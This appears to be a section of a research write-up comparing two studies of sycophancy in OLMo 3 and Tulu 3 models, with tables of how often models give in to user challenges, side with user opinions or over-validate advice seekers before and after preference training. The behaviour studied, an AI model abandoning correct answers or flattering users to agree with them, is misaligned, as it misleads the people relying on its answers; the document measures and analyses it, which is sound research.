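Yang and colleagues examined the same preference-training stage of OLMo 3 and found much smaller changes. They used three existing tests. SycEval challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, an opinion test checks whether the model sides with a view the user has expressed, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and similar behaviour in personal advice. The table compares their results with those of Blank and colleagues.

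| Test of OLMo 3 7B | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge names no alternative (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| Challenge names a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| SycEval (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Personal advice (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |

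The first two rows show that the wording of the challenge can change the result even within one study. When the user names a wrong option, the model already gives in almost every time before preference training, so the rate can't rise much. Every challenge in SycEval also names a wrong answer, and some add a false claim of expertise or an invented citation. This difference in pressure is probably an important reason the results disagree, though nobody has tested it by running SycEval with challenges that name no answer.

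Lack of room to rise can't be the whole explanation, since OLMo 3 gave in to only 60.5% of SycEval's challenges before preference training. If preference training had added the same bonus for giving in on both tests, the rise from 12.5% to 31.6% on the other test would imply a rise to about 83% on SycEval, but the observed rate was 63.8%. Preference training may therefore have made OLMo 3 more willing to doubt its own answer without making it much more willing to adopt the user's.

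The two tests also use different questions and denominators. Blank and colleagues kept only the questions that all their models answered correctly, about 7% of the full set, which favoured easy ones. Yang and colleagues counted challenges to each checkpoint's own correct answers, so the questions could change between checkpoints. If preference training helps a model answer harder questions, on which it is less confident, its switch rate may rise even if it switches no more often on the original ones. That would exaggerate the increase on SycEval, so the changing denominator probably doesn't explain why the increase was so small.

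The answer format may matter too. Blank and colleagues required a single letter after the challenge, while Yang and colleagues allowed several hundred words, which gives a model space to redo a calculation. Giving both checkpoints the same questions in both formats would show how much the format matters.

#### What an overall score can hide

Yang and colleagues emphasise that, on every test, the rate after instruction training was at least 92% of the rate after preference training. This ratio can make a substantial change look minor when both rates are high. On the opinion test, Tulu 3 sided with the user 84.8% of the time after instruction training and 92.0% after preference training, a ratio of 92%. But the share of responses that went against the user's view fell by almost half, from 15.2% to 8.0%.

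Averages can also combine changes in opposite directions. Part of the advice test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, restricted to cases in which the community decided that they had. These are OLMo 3's results on those posts:

| Response to the poster | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Offers emotional validation | 74.0% | 87.6% |
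| Avoids direct guidance | 65.8% | 83.9% |
| Accepts the poster's framing | 87.7% | 70.5% |

Preference training made the model warmer and less direct, but also more likely to question how the poster described the situation. The overall score rose by only four points, partly because it includes the validation figure from these posts but not the figures for indirectness and framing. A protocol that teaches raters to value honest disagreement might change how often the model accepts the user's framing without changing its warmth, so researchers should report these measures separately.

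#### How much preference labels could change

Both studies found that preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered Tulu 3's sycophancy score on SycEval from 50.9% to 45.1%, and Blank and colleagues also measured a fall. Across three model families and three tests, preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

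Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Instruction-training examples scored about as high on this measure as preference examples, and OLMo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many of the instruction examples. But preferred responses scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three model families. This fits Blank and colleagues' suggestion that a weak influence runs through the preference data, even though they found, using a language model as the judge, that preferred responses endorsed users' stances no more often than rejected ones.

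The sycophancy was present before preference training, but it could still have come from human preferences. Much of the instruction-training data came from other companies' models, which had already gone through preference training. Those models could have learned sycophancy from human labels and passed it on through the data.

Better labels could still help if a model already agrees with mistaken users before preference training. By the idealised formula, if it agrees 60% of the time, a reward gap of −0.2 at β = 5 would lower that rate to 36%. A protocol would have to make the reward model favour corrections to achieve this, because only reducing a positive gap to zero would leave the rate at 60%.
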